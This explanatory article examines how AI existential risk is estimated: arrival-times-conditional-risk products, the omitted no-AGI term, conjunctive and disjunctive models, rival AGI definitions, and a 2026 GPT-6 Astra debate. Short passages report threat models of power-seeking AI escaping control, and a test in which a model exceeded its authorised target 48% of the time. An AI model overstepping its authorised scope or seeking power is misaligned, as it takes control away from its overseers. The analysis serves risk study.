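# Does AI existential risk depend on AGI? Arrival, aftermath, and conjunctive and disjunctive models

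## What does it mean to split AI existential risk into arrival and aftermath?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. People who estimate this risk often ask how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) is to arrive and how likely an existential catastrophe is if it does, then multiply the two probabilities. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though the exact threshold is disputed. The philosopher Toby Ord explained a well-known estimate this way in 2020, and two philanthropic funders later built prize contests around the same two questions. This method leaves out any existential risk from AI in futures where AGI never arrives.

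Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, applies the word "existential" to human extinction and to "other ways that humanity's entire potential could be permanently lost". Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from two endpoints that can leave people alive: an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses any meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it, possibly amid material comfort. All of these outcomes are permanent, so a disaster can be enormous without being existential. The Black Death killed something like a third of Europeans, as Ord remarked to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, but civilisation in the region carried on. A disaster of that size caused by AI might not count as existential.

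### The term that the product drops

Let A be the event that AGI arrives by some stated date, and X the event that AI causes an existential catastrophe over the same period. P(A) is the arrival probability. The conditional risk, P(X | A), is the probability of the catastrophe given that AGI arrives, and it equals P(X and A) divided by P(A).

AGI either arrives by the date or does not, so every future that contains the catastrophe falls on exactly one side of that line:

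P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

Rearranging the definition of conditional probability turns P(X and A) into P(A) × P(X | A), and the same step works for "not A". Hence

P(X) = P(A) × P(X | A) + P(not A) × P(X | not A)

This is the law of total probability. The usual two-factor estimate includes only the term before the plus sign. The no-AGI term, after the plus sign, is the probability that AGI does not arrive multiplied by the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe in that case. Without it, the estimate correctly gives the probability that AGI arrives and an AI catastrophe also happens, but this can only match or understate the full risk.

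How much risk is left out depends on the probabilities. Suppose the conditional risk is 10% and the risk without AGI is 2%. These figures are for illustration and don't come from a published estimate.

| Arrival probability (illustrative) | Product alone | No-AGI term | Total risk | Share the product omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 1% |
| 60% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 6.8% | 12% |
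| 20% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 3.6% | 44% |

The omission therefore matters most to people who doubt that AGI is coming. The omitted part divided by the counted part equals the odds against arrival times the ratio of the risk without AGI to the risk with it. With a 20% chance of arrival and a risk ratio of 0.2, the odds against arrival are 4 to 1, and the omitted part is 0.8 times the counted part. If the chance of arrival is zero, the product is zero, but the total risk is still 2% on these made-up numbers.

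People disagree about whether 2% is close to right, and the arithmetic can't settle it. McAleese (2022) argued in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a major existential threat might need the deep, cross-domain understanding that lets people carry out complex long-term plans or invent powerful technologies. On that view, the no-AGI term is close to zero. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that more limited systems can already create difficult control problems when firms or governments deploy them at scale or connect them to consequential decisions, but they add that a control problem is far from a demonstrated route to extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe the risk that follows transformative AI (AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people) as "broadly agreed to be the prime contributor" to the risk of extinction this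 century. That may well be true, but some of the risk could still come from other sources, and estimating how much requires a separate argument.

### Ord's estimate and the two contests

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated a one in ten chance that unaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, the largest single contribution to his total existential risk estimate of about one in six. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he saw about a 50% chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century and, if it does, an 80% chance that humanity survives the transition still in charge of its future. The remaining 20% chance of failure gives a total risk of 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%.

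Ord based the 50% on his knowledge of the field and on surveys of AI experts and of the public, which he said gave about the same number. He had no survey for the 20%. He argued that the people trying to align AI with human values find the work extremely difficult and are not that hopeful, so it seemed hard to put the chance of success above 80%. He claimed little precision for the product of the two, and thought a critic who said 2% would not be all that far away. *The Precipice* warns readers that its estimates show only "the right order of magnitude", a caveat that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes.

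Readers can easily mistake a product like this for one of its factors. McAleese compiled a table of estimates of how likely artificial superintelligence is to cause an existential catastrophe. It lists 18% from one expert survey, 5% from another, and 10% from Ord's *The Precipice*, with the note "in the 21st century". The survey figures are conditional on very capable machines existing. Ord's 10% already includes the even chance that they never do, and his conditional figure is 20%. A reader who took the 10% for a conditional risk and multiplied it by a 50% arrival probability would discount for non-arrival twice and get 5%.

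Ord's figure covers *unaligned* AI, so he counts some other dangers involving AI elsewhere. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he discusses language models that could help bad actors engineer and release new pathogens, but he treats this as a pandemic risk. *The Precipice* had given engineered pandemics their own estimate of one in thirty. A catastrophe of that kind in a world without AGI would therefore belong to the no-AGI term of an AI estimate, but to a different category in Ord's estimates. His total can include it even though his AI figure does not. Adding a no-AGI term to his AI figure and then summing his categories would count it twice.

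The Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, turned the split into a competition in 2022. Nick Beckstead, who announced it, set out three propositions with a current probability for each:

- "AGI will be developed by January 1, 2043": 20%.
- AGI will be developed by January 1, 2100: 60%.
- If AGI is developed by 2070, "humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential" through loss of control of AGI: 15%.

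The fund offered $500,000 for published analysis that moved one of these probabilities far enough, such as moving the conditional risk down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for moving that risk below 3% or above 75%. FTX went bankrupt within months, and Beckstead later added that the prizes would very probably not be paid. The probabilities were his own, and he described them as fair betting odds rather than the output of a detailed model.

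Multiplying them gives 3% for AGI by 2043 and 9% for AGI by 2100. Beckstead's table contains neither product, and the multiplication is not quite valid because his 15% supposes AGI by 2070. Applying it to the 60% for 2100 assumes that an AGI built in 2090 would be as dangerous as one built in 2040, which many people would deny. McAleese, for example, guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would carry a 50% risk of existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would reduce the risk by about one percentage point. By that very rough estimate, the conditional risk would be 29% for arrival in 2043 and 2% for arrival in 2070. A single P(X | A) is an average over possible arrival dates, so it changes when the probabilities of those dates change.

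Beckstead's announcement also handled the no-AGI case in a way that a quick reader could miss. It counted AGI as developed if AI systems powered a transformation comparable to one in which cheap AI could replace human labour entirely, and it added that causing human extinction or drastically limiting humanity's future "automatically counts". Under that rule, an AI system that ended humanity without being able to do most human jobs would be AGI by definition. The no-AGI term shrinks toward zero, and the risk moves into the arrival probability and the conditional risk. This is legitimate bookkeeping, provided that whoever supplies the arrival probability knows about the clause. A forecaster who takes the 20% from a survey about human-level performance has used a different A. (How far competing definitions move the estimate is a subject in itself.)

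The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a successor contest with $225,000 in prizes. One question was "What is the probability that AGI is developed by January 1, 2043?" The other was how likely "an existential catastrophe due to loss of control over an AGI system" would be, given that AGI is developed by 2070. The organisation defined AGI, roughly, as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at human cost or less. It called the concept "notoriously thorny" and welcomed essays about related concepts, because its real interest was the threat from advanced AI systems. The contest drew 135 submissions, according to *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023).

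The judging panel's own probabilities ran from about 10% to about 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to about 50% for catastrophe given AGI by 2070. Ignoring the mismatch of dates, multiplying the lowest pair gives 0.5% and multiplying the highest gives 22.5%. The published ranges do not show which panelist held which pair of estimates, and perhaps nobody held either extreme. Still, a factor of 45 between the extremes, within a panel chosen by one organisation, suggests that the evidence constrained both estimates only loosely.

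Neither contest asked for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe without AGI.

Arrival estimates have moved since then. McAleese reported in August 2022 that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put even odds on AGI by 2041, while Growiec and Prettner cite a Metaculus median of 2032 for transformative AI as of April 2026. The two forecasts may not concern the same threshold, so the nine-year difference only suggests a shift. Ord remains more cautious, telling Wiblin (2026) in an interview recorded in July 2026 that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. If arrival this century is close to certain, the top row of the illustrative table applies and the omission is small over the century, though it may not be small for a deadline of 2030 or 2035.

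### When the catastrophe comes, and what causes it

The formula sorts futures by whether AGI arrives. It does not imply that AGI causes the damage in futures where it arrives, or that all is well in futures where it does not.

A catastrophe can prevent AGI from arriving. In another invented case, AGI is certain to arrive by 2100 unless something stops the research, and only two things could: a 1% chance that a weaker AI system helps someone wipe out humanity, and a separate 1% chance that a nuclear war ends AI research for good. The probability that AGI arrives is 98%. The probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe given that AGI doesn't arrive, P(X | not A), is 50%, because the weaker AI system accounts for half of the remaining 2%. The no-AGI term, P(not A) × P(X | not A), is still only 1%. A high P(X | not A) may mean merely that catastrophe is one of the few things that could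 prevent AGI, so it is hard to interpret without P(not A).

An existential catastrophe can also come before AGI, since it can leave people alive who later build AGI. Suppose a regime uses surveillance software well short of AGI to make its rule permanent, and its engineers build AGI thirty years later. By 2100 both A and X are true. Under the law of total probability, this future correctly counts toward P(A) × P(X | A), although AGI had nothing to do with the loss. It is therefore a mistake to read P(X | A) as "the risk that AGI creates."

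The cause of a catastrophe also matters after AGI arrives, since it might come from a rogue AGI, people using an obedient one, a lesser AI system, or something unrelated to AI. The contests asked only about loss of control. Beckstead's announcement also named the danger that people with an edge in advanced AI could seize massive power and misuse it, but none of its three probabilities covered this. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their focus on AI takeover leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, and that the total risk from transformative AI should therefore be greater than their analysis allows. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that such risks are not one-shot, since misuse, for example, could happen long after AGI first appears, by which time a question with an early deadline would have closed.

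Estimates of existential risk can depend heavily on which causes are counted. In a June 2023 comment on the discussion *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, Matthew Barnett put his probability in the single digits if "doom" means that AI suddenly takes over and quickly kills everyone. He gave a higher figure for human extinction or disempowerment "regardless of the cause", especially over very long horizons. Comparing his lower figure with someone else's higher one for the broader definition would make a difference in definitions look like a disagreement about risk.

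To separate timing from cause in a given scenario, we can ask whether AGI existed when the catastrophe happened and whether AGI caused it. If someone used a chatbot to design a pathogen before AGI existed, the answer to both is no. If someone misused a narrow system in 2060, when AGI was already running elsewhere, AGI existed but did not cause the catastrophe. The risk *from* AGI covers only scenarios where the answer to both is yes, and loss-of-control scenarios are a subset of these.

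P(X | not A) covers all futures in which AGI doesn't arrive, whether because of stagnation, war or a treaty, so it doesn't necessarily describe what would follow if governments stopped AGI on purpose. To assess the effect of delay, McAleese uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which build up for as long as humanity stays exposed (asteroids, nuclear war), and step risks, which spike at one transition. McAleese estimates that a year's delay reduces the step risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point and adds about 0.0001 of a percentage point of risk from natural hazards. Human-made dangers could add much more during the delay. Those catastrophes lower the probability that AGI arrives and, if AI plays no part in them, add nothing to X.

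### "All of these" and "any of these"

Ord's 50% and 20% form the shortest possible conjunctive model, in which the outcome occurs only if every listed condition holds. In a disjunctive model, any one of the listed conditions is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a topic page on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, gives Joseph Carlsmith's six-condition model of power-seeking AI as a conjunctive example and Nate Soares's account of AGI ruin as a disjunctive one.

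For a conjunction the right calculation is the chain rule:

P(C1 and C2 and C3) = P(C1) × P(C2 | C1) × P(C3 | C1 and C2)

Each factor after the first is the probability of a condition given that the earlier ones have come true. This matters because multiplying the stand-alone probabilities gives the right result only if the conditions are independent. When two conditions each have a 50% probability, the probability that both hold is 25% if they are independent, 50% if they always occur together, and zero if they exclude each other. Whatever the dependence, a conjunction cannot be more probable than its least probable member.

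For a disjunction of two routes the union rule applies:

P(R1 or R2) = P(R1) + P(R2) − P(R1 and R2)

The subtraction is needed because the sum counts the futures in which both routes are open twice. Two routes at 10% each give 19% if they are independent, 10% if they always occur together, and 20% if they never do. The formula for three routes adds the three probabilities, subtracts the three pairwise overlaps and adds back the triple overlap. The probability of a disjunction is at least that of its most probable member and at most the sum of its members' probabilities.

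Real routes to catastrophe need not be independent. *Against racing to AGI* lists four: takeover by misaligned AGI, catastrophic misuse of aligned AGI, an accumulation of smaller harms, and gradual takeover by aligned AGI. The paper notes that several independent risks would raise the total risk, but that some of these may be anti-correlated. Learning that misaligned takeover is unrealistic might make misuse more likely, presumably because an AGI that reliably obeys is more useful to someone with bad aims. Anti-correlated routes overlap less than independent ones, so the total risk is closer to the sum of their individual probabilities.

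Writing a risk in conjunctive or disjunctive form does not by itself make its probability low or high, because any event written one way can be written the other. Under De Morgan's laws, "not (P and Q)" means the same as "not P or not Q", and "not (P or Q)" means the same as "not P and not Q". If catastrophe requires both C1 and C2, it is avoided if either fails. If either R1 or R2 is enough to cause catastrophe, safety requires avoiding both. For the independent pair above, the chain rule gives a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of avoiding both, so the probability of catastrophe is 19%, the same figure the union rule gave. A commenter in the discussion *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* called the choice "a false dichotomy" for this reason. The law of total probability combines both forms: X happens if AGI arrives and AI causes a catastrophe, *or* if AGI does not arrive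 and AI causes one anyway.

The EA Forum's page gives a mixed example, a disaster that happens if C1 and C2 both hold or if C3 does. If the three conditions are independent and have made-up probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, C1 and C2 both hold with probability 20%, and the disaster has probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%. The same disaster can be written purely as a list of requirements, where "C1 or C3" and "C2 or C3" must both hold. Their probabilities are 55% and 46%, which multiply to about 25%. This is too low because C3 appears in both requirements, so they are not independent. Once "C1 or C3" holds, the probability of "C2 or C3" rises from 46% to about 51%, and multiplying 55% by that figure gives 28%.

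If one analyst lists steps and another lists routes, and they report different probabilities for the same event, the difference in format alone does not explain the gap. One of them may have left out a route or multiplied the probabilities of dependent steps as if they were independent, or they may disagree about how dangerous AI is.

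## What has to arrive, and does the definition of AGI change the estimate?

The formula in the previous section works for any event A, so whoever uses it has to decide what must arrive. Some analysts choose a level of ability, such as matching an educated adult on a battery of tests, while others choose AI's effect on the world or its power over people. Switching thresholds can move a forecast of arrival by decades. The total risk should stay the same, because relabelling a system doesn't make it more or less dangerous. To keep it the same, the analyst has to re-estimate the conditional risk and the no-AGI term for the new definition.

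### Thresholds of ability

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed a scale called "Levels of AGI", which grades a system by its generality (narrow or general) and by how it performs against adults who have the skill in question. On most cognitive tasks, a Competent AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert AGI reaches the 90th percentile, an Exceptional AGI reaches the 99th, and an artificial superintelligence outperforms everyone. The scale excludes physical tasks, and a system can qualify by demonstrating the required ability without being deployed.

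The lowest level is Emerging AGI, which matches or somewhat exceeds an unskilled person. Morris and colleagues put the ChatGPT of September 2023 there, so on the loosest reading of their scale AGI arrived years ago. They thought Competent AGI came closest to most older definitions, but they expected most worries about existential risk to emerge starting two levels higher, at Exceptional AGI and then superintelligence. They thought the danger below Expert level comes mainly from what people do with AI. An estimate that uses Competent AGI as its A may therefore include many futures in which nobody builds the systems that prompt most of the worry. They rate autonomy on a separate scale because a developer can build a very capable system without letting it act alone.

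The scale doesn't include a list of tasks or a passing score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which offers a framework for judging claims about AGI, points out that the scale has no single threshold and no settled procedure for revising its levels. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats the levels as a first step and tries to fill the gaps with a taxonomy of human cognition. It argues that existing tests don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

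*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead sets a single threshold, defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, mathematics, working memory and hearing. Each ability counts for 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience.

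Hendrycks and colleagues say that this score doesn't measure economic value or likely automation. It doesn't measure danger either. Rhythm and musical judgement together account for two points, so a system that failed only those tests would score 98% and would not be AGI. The paper lists several kinds of "strategically relevant AI" that could come before or after AGI, including AI that can engineer pandemic pathogens, AI that can run sophisticated cyber campaigns against infrastructure, and AI that can do all of AI research without people.

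The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, uses a much stricter definition. It requires AGI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in just one is enough to delay arrival.

The forecasting site Metaculus defines general AI by lists of tests. For its "weakly general" AI, a single system has to pass a text-based Turing test, do well on a set of language puzzles and the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Its "first general" AI has to pass a longer and more adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems, and assemble a model car. Assembling the car requires physical skill, which Morris and Hendrycks leave out, and has no obvious connection with existential danger.

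### Thresholds of effect and power

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" by its effect. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) quotes a version covering any AI that sets off a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. No laboratory test of a single system could show that it meets this definition. Carlsmith notes that AI progress that disempowered all humans would qualify automatically. In that case, the transformation would be the outcome he is trying to forecast rather than its cause. Like the clause in Beckstead's contest under which causing extinction "automatically counts" as AGI, this definition places almost every AI catastrophe among the cases where the AI in question has arrived.

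Carlsmith designed his own threshold around one danger, AI that seeks power over people. An APS system has three properties:

- It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives.
- Its picture of the world is good enough to show, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining or keeping power over humans would achieve.

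AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, has the second property, agentic planning, but not the third, strategic awareness, because it models only the game. A chatbot that writes a business plan on request, without using the plan to choose its own actions, lacks the second. Carlsmith says that an APS system need not be AGI and can consist of many smaller systems working together. His test is based on abilities that he chose because they lead to power.

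In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger call AI "prepotent" if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat at least as much as humanity has, in a way that humanity could not stop. The definition requires power but not generality, so a prepotent system might be very bad at most human jobs.

These choices leave different amounts of risk on the other side of the line.

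| Threshold | What it measures | What could still go wrong below it |
|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Ability on most cognitive tasks | Misuse of narrower or weaker systems |
| AGI score of 100% (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Ability in ten domains | Anything done by a system that is brilliant at virology but has no long-term memory |
| First general AI (Metaculus) | Ability on set tests, including a physical one | Anything done by a system that can't assemble a model car |
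| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Ability in every mainly non-physical occupation | Anything done by a system that falls short in a few of them |
| APS system (Carlsmith) | Ability at tasks that confer power, with planning and strategic awareness | Misuse and accidents, but little deliberate power-seeking by AI |
| Transformative AI (Karnofsky) | Effect on the world | Very little, since a completed catastrophe would usually count as the transition |
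| Prepotent AI (Critch and Krueger) | Power over humanity's habitat | Perhaps harm from AI that people could have stopped and didn't |

### The same risk under two definitions

Suppose two analysts disagree only about which of two thresholds should be called AGI. Any system that meets the strict threshold also meets the loose one, so every possible future falls into one of three groups. All the numbers are invented.

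| Futures (illustrative) | Probability | Risk of catastrophe in that group | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI meets both thresholds | 40% | 13.5% | 5.4% |
| AI meets only the loose threshold | 40% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| AI meets neither | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |

The analyst with the loose definition counts the top two rows as AGI. Their combined probability is 80% and they contribute 6.4 percentage points of risk, so the conditional risk is 6.4 / 80, or 8%:

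0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 1% = 6.6%

For the analyst with the strict definition, only the top row is AGI. The bottom two rows have a combined probability of 60% and contribute 1.2 points, so the risk without AGI is 2%:

0.4 × 13.5% + 0.6 × 2% = 6.6%

Only the definition of AGI has changed. The middle row's one percentage point of risk has moved into the no-AGI term, whose share of the total rises from 3% to 18%. If the analysts published only the product, as most two-factor estimates do, one would report 6.4% and the other 5.4%, and readers might look for a disagreement that doesn't exist.

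Taking the arrival probability from one definition and the conditional risk from another causes much larger errors. The strict arrival probability times the loose conditional risk is 0.4 × 8% = 3.2%, while the loose arrival probability times the strict conditional risk is 0.8 × 13.5% = 10.8%. The mistake is easy to make because forecasts of arrival and estimates of conditional risk usually come from different people, who may all write "AGI" but mean different things by it.

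Making the threshold stricter can never shrink the no-AGI term, because it only adds to the futures counted as having no AGI. It needn't raise the conditional risk. That risk rises here because the futures that meet the invented strict threshold are more dangerous. A requirement to assemble a model car might delay arrival by years without selecting for more dangerous futures.

The equality also depends on counting the same catastrophes under each definition of AGI. Open Philanthropy's contest counted only catastrophes from loss of control over an AGI system. Under that wording, a stricter definition lowers the estimate because it excludes catastrophes caused by systems that no longer qualify as AGI.

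Carlsmith writes that he has yet to hear of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for risk, and he doubts that one exists. He leans toward a necessary threshold, which includes some systems that might not be all that threatening. This choice raises the probability that a qualifying system arrives and lowers the risk conditional on its arrival. Leaning toward a sufficient threshold has the opposite effects and leaves more of the risk in systems that fall below the threshold.

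### How far forecasts move with the definition

As of 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median forecast of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The expected date is about 22 years later under the strictest of these thresholds than under the loosest.

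The definitions don't account for all of that gap, because different people answered the questions. The institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the experts' median probability that most of the panel will agree it has arrived by then is 80%. A forecaster who held both medians would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

An older survey that Carlsmith cites avoids the first problem because the same group of experts answered both questions. In 2017 they gave a median probability of more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on how they were asked, that by 2066 unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For "full automation of labor" by 2066 they gave 3% or 10%, again depending on how they were asked. The second probability is at most a third of the first whichever figures one compares, although full automation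 might seem likely to follow soon after machines can do every task better and more cheaply. Carlsmith calls the answers notably inconsistent and advises against giving the specific numbers much weight. The inconsistency is still a reason for caution about combining a survey's arrival probability with someone else's conditional risk.

Different definitions don't explain every disagreement. Open Philanthropy's contest judges gave very different probabilities of AGI by 2043 under a single definition. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, who entered the contest, estimated under 1% for a very similar threshold.

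The choice of definition matters most for near deadlines. Metaculus forecasters expect AGI under the weakly general definition before the end of the decade, so nearly all the AI risk of the 2030s would come after its arrival. Under the institute's definition, AGI probably won't exist for most or all of the 2030s. An estimate for 2035 that counted only what happens after arrival would then leave out anything earlier systems do, including some that may already be better than people at hacking or biology.

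### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, doubt that any general capability threshold deserves this much attention. They argue that AGI, unlike the first nuclear weapons, would not be obvious when it arrived and would not have immediate effects. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread through the economy because firms had to develop products, train workers and reorganise around them, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. They say that nobody needs to do anything differently if a company announces that it has built AGI.

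In its discussion of catastrophic risk, "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks it is given, from power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. People decide how much power a system gets, for example by choosing whether it can order materials, direct experiments or act without review. The paper argues that people can keep AI as a supervised tool however capable it becomes, and that commercial incentives backed by regulation will favour doing so. It therefore rejects the idea of a critical point after which humanity can't stay in control.

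They also find a flaw in each way of defining AGI. Definitions based on effects can't guide anyone in advance, because whether AI outperforms a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it experiment on people. Definitions based on a system's internal workings are hard to apply because those workings are hard to observe. Definitions based on benchmarks encourage developers to build systems that score well without necessarily being useful.

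In the extreme version of this view, crossing the threshold does not change the risk, so P(X | A) equals P(X | not A). With the invented total of 6.6% and a 40% chance of arrival, the product would be only 2.6% and the no-AGI term would be 4.0%. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AGI marks no discontinuity, the usual product is a poor estimate of the total risk, which could still be large. They think the risk is manageable because of a separate claim, that people will continue to control what AI is allowed to do.

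A threshold can be worth keeping even if nobody notices the day AI crosses it and the economy takes decades to respond, as long as it marks a change in what AI can do to people. Carlsmith intends his threshold to mark such a change. He observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a strategically aware system with bad objectives might work against the people trying to contain it. His list of abilities includes hacking and persuasion, which are also ways of getting power that nobody granted. This weakens the distinction between capability and power, because an owner sets a system's permissions, but a system that is good enough at hacking may not stay within them.

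OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch post for the model of that name, reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. Without production safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and the more capable Astra never did. So AI can already overstep its limits, but greater capability doesn't have to make this worse. One company's test of its own product is limited evidence, though. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI has since abandoned the planned rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

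Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if AI could improve itself recursively, progress in AI methods might speed up without limit and some effects might be sudden, so they want early-warning systems for recursive self-improvement. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this ability, because either could come without the other. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same distinction, listing "Recursive AI" separately from AGI. There seems to be more common ground than the title *AGI is not a milestone* suggests, since a threshold for a particular danger may be useful where a general one isn't.

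Some of the dispute may be about which systems to call AGI. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the EA Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan foresees chief executives being able to hand most or all of a company's big decisions to AI. The post argues that such a system would probably be AGI, or close to it, even if people only let it give advice. A company that always followed the advice would also have given the system a good deal of power, whatever its formal permissions.

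### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. But Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted that the company's launch materials make no formal claim that Astra is AGI. Days before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

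Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that Huang "gave no evidence and no definitions", and said that Astra met only one or two points of a ten-point definition Marcus had shared (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026).

Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and measures how efficiently it works out what to do. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports two results. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, and in that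 setup it also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

OpenAI's launch post put the 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%, but the lower score came from the standard software. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large jump. Live Science calls the second setup inaccessible to rival developers, but TNW says it uses documented features any developer can call.

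ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra's results a major milestone but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it had said that saturating it would not prove AGI. The benchmark's environments have fixed rules and definite goals, so even a perfect score would not show how a system would handle the messiness of the real world.

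OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests automation of multi-step workflows. Neither score by itself shows whether Astra outperforms the people who do such work. The evidence on hacking is clearer. OpenAI says that Astra found and used two previously unknown software vulnerabilities during one evaluation, and that the model meets the company's own "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This hacking ability is more relevant to what AI can do to people than the AGI label is.

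Someone who accepts Brockman's claim, made at a press briefing, might raise Beckstead's probability of AGI by 2043 from 20% to 100% and leave his 15% risk conditional on AGI unchanged. The overall risk estimate would then rise from 3% to 15%. This is justified only if Astra meets the definition of AGI used for the 15% estimate.

In the invented three-group example, if Astra meets the loose threshold but not yet the strict one, that rules out the futures in which AI meets neither. The probability that AI eventually meets the strict threshold should then rise from 40% to 50%, and the total risk from 6.6% to 8%. An analyst who mistook Astra for AGI in the strict sense would raise the total risk to 13.5%.

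## Could AI cause a sudden existential catastrophe without AGI?

A sudden catastrophe caused by AI weaker than AGI would probably work through dangers that already exist. AI might help someone engineer a pandemic, mislead the people who can order a nuclear launch, or knock out the power and communications that cities depend on. Any of these could kill a great many people, and some require very little of the AI. It is much harder to get from mass death to human extinction, or to a collapse from which survivors could never recover. (This sets aside rules like Beckstead's, under which any AI that ended humanity would count as AGI.)

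### What an extinction argument has to explain

People live in a wide range of environments. To cause human extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all of them and leave the rest unable to support themselves or reproduce, as *Extinction of the human species* points out. It would also have to exceed humanity's ability to understand and respond to the threat.

Sienicki and Sienicki set a similar test for any proposed route, which they call the pathway-and-barrier approach. Its proponent has to show how AI creates a hazard, how the hazard does real damage, how the damage spreads across the world, and why efforts to stop it fail. Those steps establish only a civilisation-scale catastrophe, so a further argument must explain why humanity would not survive or would not recover. Evidence for one step isn't evidence for the next, so a chatbot's high score on a virology test doesn't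 show that a pandemic could reach everyone on Earth.

They also write the last part of this argument as a formula. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, E an existential outcome of any kind, and Q the probability that humanity avoids every existential outcome once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

The final term covers existential outcomes that need no such catastrophe, such as a slow and permanent loss of human influence. The preprint gives no numerical estimates for these quantities, but invented figures can illustrate the effect of Q. If the catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening and Q is 98%, the probability of reaching an existential outcome through it is 0.1%. If Q is 80%, the probability is 1%. Two people who agree on how likely AI is to cause the catastrophe could therefore differ tenfold on this risk because one thinks humanity is more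 resilient.

It is especially hard to show that a collapse would be permanent. If survivors hadn't rebuilt after a century, that would show only that recovery was slow. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for a reason why survivors could never rebuild enough for a viable future, even one without today's institutions or technologies.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

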